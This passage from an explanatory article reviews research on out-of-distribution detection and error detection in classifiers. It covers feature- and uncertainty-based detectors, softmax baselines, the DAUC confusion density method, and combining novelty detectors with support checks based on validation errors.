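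They illustrate this with familiar values from a bell curve centred on 0 and novel values from one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The familiar density is the same at −2 and 2, but the ratio of novel to familiar density is 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2. If half of all values are novel, a value of −2 has a 0.25% chance of being novel and a value of 2 has an 88% chance. Using the exact familiar density to rank values by novelty gives an AUROC of 0.86, while ranking them from low to high gives 0.92.

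For a support check, equal densities at −2 and 2 are correct, because both values have the same number of known examples nearby. Where a novel value would be likely to fall is irrelevant. Density is therefore better suited to measuring support than to detecting novelty, though it can still mislead, as with the bell curve in 100 dimensions.

Most of Li and colleagues' paper concerns detectors built on classifiers, which they divide into two groups. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's activations are from those of the training data. Uncertainty-based detectors measure how uncertain the network's choice of class is. Neither kind measures whether the input comes from another distribution.

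Nothing in training makes a network learn features that it doesn't need for its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. A covariance-adjusted distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.54.

To see how much of this error any feature-based detector could avoid, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of both familiar and novel images, though real detectors can't train on the novel ones. Even with activations from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on a difficult set of novel images. A nonlinear method could do better, so this isn't a strict limit.

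Distances also include many features that are irrelevant to a given kind of novelty. Choosing the most useful features improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what the novel images will look like.

Uncertainty-based detectors have trouble distinguishing novel images from familiar ones that are hard to label. For example, a photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, all valid classes. When Li and colleagues compared such images with novel ones, the AUROC was only around 0.6. Valdenegro-Toro shows the same problem in a network trained on handwritten digits, which gives high uncertainty for some digits and very low uncertainty for some pictures of clothing.

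In tests on 14 networks, uncertainty-based detectors that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of novel ones on average. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the corresponding acceptance rate was above 95% on sentence pairs from a second collection. But that collection uses the same task and labels, so the model may well have been right about many of the pairs. Accepting those predictions would not necessarily be a mistake, even though the detector would have failed to flag the pairs as novel.

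### Attempts to repair the detectors

Li and colleagues then tested several common remedies:

- **Training on outliers.** They trained a network to be unsure about a set of unrelated images. This helped it detect most sets of new classes but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- **Adding an "other" class.** They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then put bottles and cans in the "other" class but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.
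- **Measuring uncertainty about the model.** This kind of uncertainty shrinks as training data grows, so it became less useful for detecting novelty when they added familiar data.
- **Combining distance and uncertainty.** This helped on some networks and data sets but gave no consistent advantage.

The criticism applies only partly to support checks. Confusing ambiguous images with novel ones matters less if the aim is to find doubtful predictions, since a network is more likely to be wrong on both. But the overlap between cats and dogs is just as serious a problem for support checks, because a dog's nearest validated neighbours would be correctly classified cats.

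*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that classifier-based detectors could not reliably recognise brain recordings from other data sets, while generative methods could. The classifier-based detectors helped identify uncertain predictions, including those on familiar recordings. Combining the two methods protected against both unfamiliar recordings and uncertain predictions. The finding about classifiers agrees with the earlier work by Li and colleagues. However, they found that generative models can fail badly on images, so the success of generative methods may depend on the type of data.

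### Testing scores on errors

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared how well scores from several research fields detect a classifier's errors. The tests covered six image collections, including tissue samples and wildlife camera photographs. They used ordinary test images, corrupted images, and images from new subclasses of known classes and from completely new classes.

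The next table compares the softmax probability of the predicted class with a covariance-adjusted distance between activations, for a large image network trained on CIFAR-100. Each figure is the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better.

| Test images | Softmax probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
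| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes, but clearly worse on new subclasses. Across the whole benchmark, no score consistently beat the softmax probability or its average over repeated runs with dropout. OOD detection methods were mainly useful on new classes very different from the known ones.

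Earlier studies may have underestimated softmax because of a rounding error. When a network is very confident, standard 32-bit arithmetic can round many different probabilities to exactly 1, which erases their order. For one network on CIFAR-10, using 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 0.86 to 0.95.

These results are a reason to be cautious about support checks that rely on distance alone. None of the scores in the benchmark used the record of errors on nearby validation examples, so the results don't show whether that record would help. Any new check should at least beat the softmax probability, which takes almost no computation.

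### Novel, near a boundary or often misclassified

*What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, 2022) introduces DAUC, a method that uses kernel density estimates in the network's penultimate layer to distinguish between reasons for doubting a prediction.

An input counts as novel if its density among the training examples is lower than that of every training example. For other inputs, DAUC divides the validation examples into groups by true class and predicted class, then estimates the density of each group at the new input. The results form a *confusion density matrix*. If P(a, b) is the density of examples of class a that the network classified as b, and the new prediction is class j, then

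boundary score = Σ P(c, c),

misclassification score = Σ P(c, j),

where both sums run over every class c other than j. The boundary score is high when correctly classified examples of other classes are close. The misclassification score is high near examples that the network wrongly put in class j.

Suppose the network classifies a pump reading as healthy. Its 1,000 validated readings include 60 faulty ones that it classified correctly and 20 faulty ones that it misclassified as healthy. Two of the 60 and ten of the 20 are near the new reading. With a flat kernel, which counts nearby readings, the boundary score is 2/60 ≈ 0.03 and the misclassification score is 10/20 = 0.5.

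These scores are not probabilities of error, because each group's density is divided by the group's size. If the network had missed only one faulty pump and that pump's reading was nearby, the misclassification score would be 1. To estimate the probability of error, the operator would also need to know how many nearby readings the network got right.

Sun, van Breugel and colleagues tested DAUC on a mixture of ordinary digits, deliberately ambiguous digits and pictures of clothing. It identified all the clothing as novel, with no false alarms. Its F1 score for the ambiguous digits was 0.96.

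In a separate test of detecting misclassified examples, precision was 92% and recall was 93%, but half the examples were misclassified. If only 5% were misclassified and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 37%.

They also used DAUC to examine other measures of uncertainty. The 5% of inputs on which an ensemble of networks was least certain were almost all clothing. Dropout did much worse, with some clothing among its most certain predictions. Two methods meant to measure uncertainty can therefore flag quite different inputs.

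DAUC comes closer to a full support check than the OOD detectors because it looks for both similar training data and errors on similar validation data. Its categories also suggest different remedies. Novel inputs need new labels, while inputs near a boundary may only need further training. Groups of repeated errors far from a boundary may require a different network.

### The evidence in 2026

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection generally did poorly at finding errors. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that complicated scores have rarely beaten simple ones based on a network's ordinary output. It also cites a medical imaging benchmark in which no score was best in every setting.

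How well detectors work on models that analyse computer code can vary greatly with the task. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), one kind of change to the code substantially reduced the models' performance, yet every detector for classification tasks had an AUROC below 0.59 on it. When the detectors had to accept 95% of familiar code, they rejected 5 to 16% of changed code, while random guessing would reject 5%. On a search task with another kind of change, the score for how well a result matched the query had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.58 for neighbour distance.

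There is good evidence that novelty scores don't reliably detect prediction errors. There is much less evidence on whether support checks based on validation errors do better under the same conditions, because the large benchmarks have mostly compared other methods.

### When to run both checks

In the example with 1,000 inputs, an operator could flag every input that either check flags. This would catch 70 of the 85 errors and reduce the error rate among accepted predictions to 1.8%. Adding the novelty detector to the support check would catch ten more errors but raise 50 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing an error is worse than making five unnecessary inspections.

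Novelty detection is also useful for whole batches of inputs. Suppose cold starts rise from 1% to 10% of pump readings in winter. A support check can flag each one because the network was wrong on all ten validated cold starts. But the network's overall accuracy would fall from 96% to about 87%, and guarantees based on the old calibration set would no longer hold. A test on 200 readings would easily detect the change, since about 20 would be cold starts instead of the expected two.

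Running a support check alongside an out-of-distribution detector helps most when the two use different features. If a network gives dogs the same activations as cats, neighbour distance and local accuracy computed from those activations won't reveal the problem. A novelty detector that uses the raw image or a separately trained network might still flag the dog.
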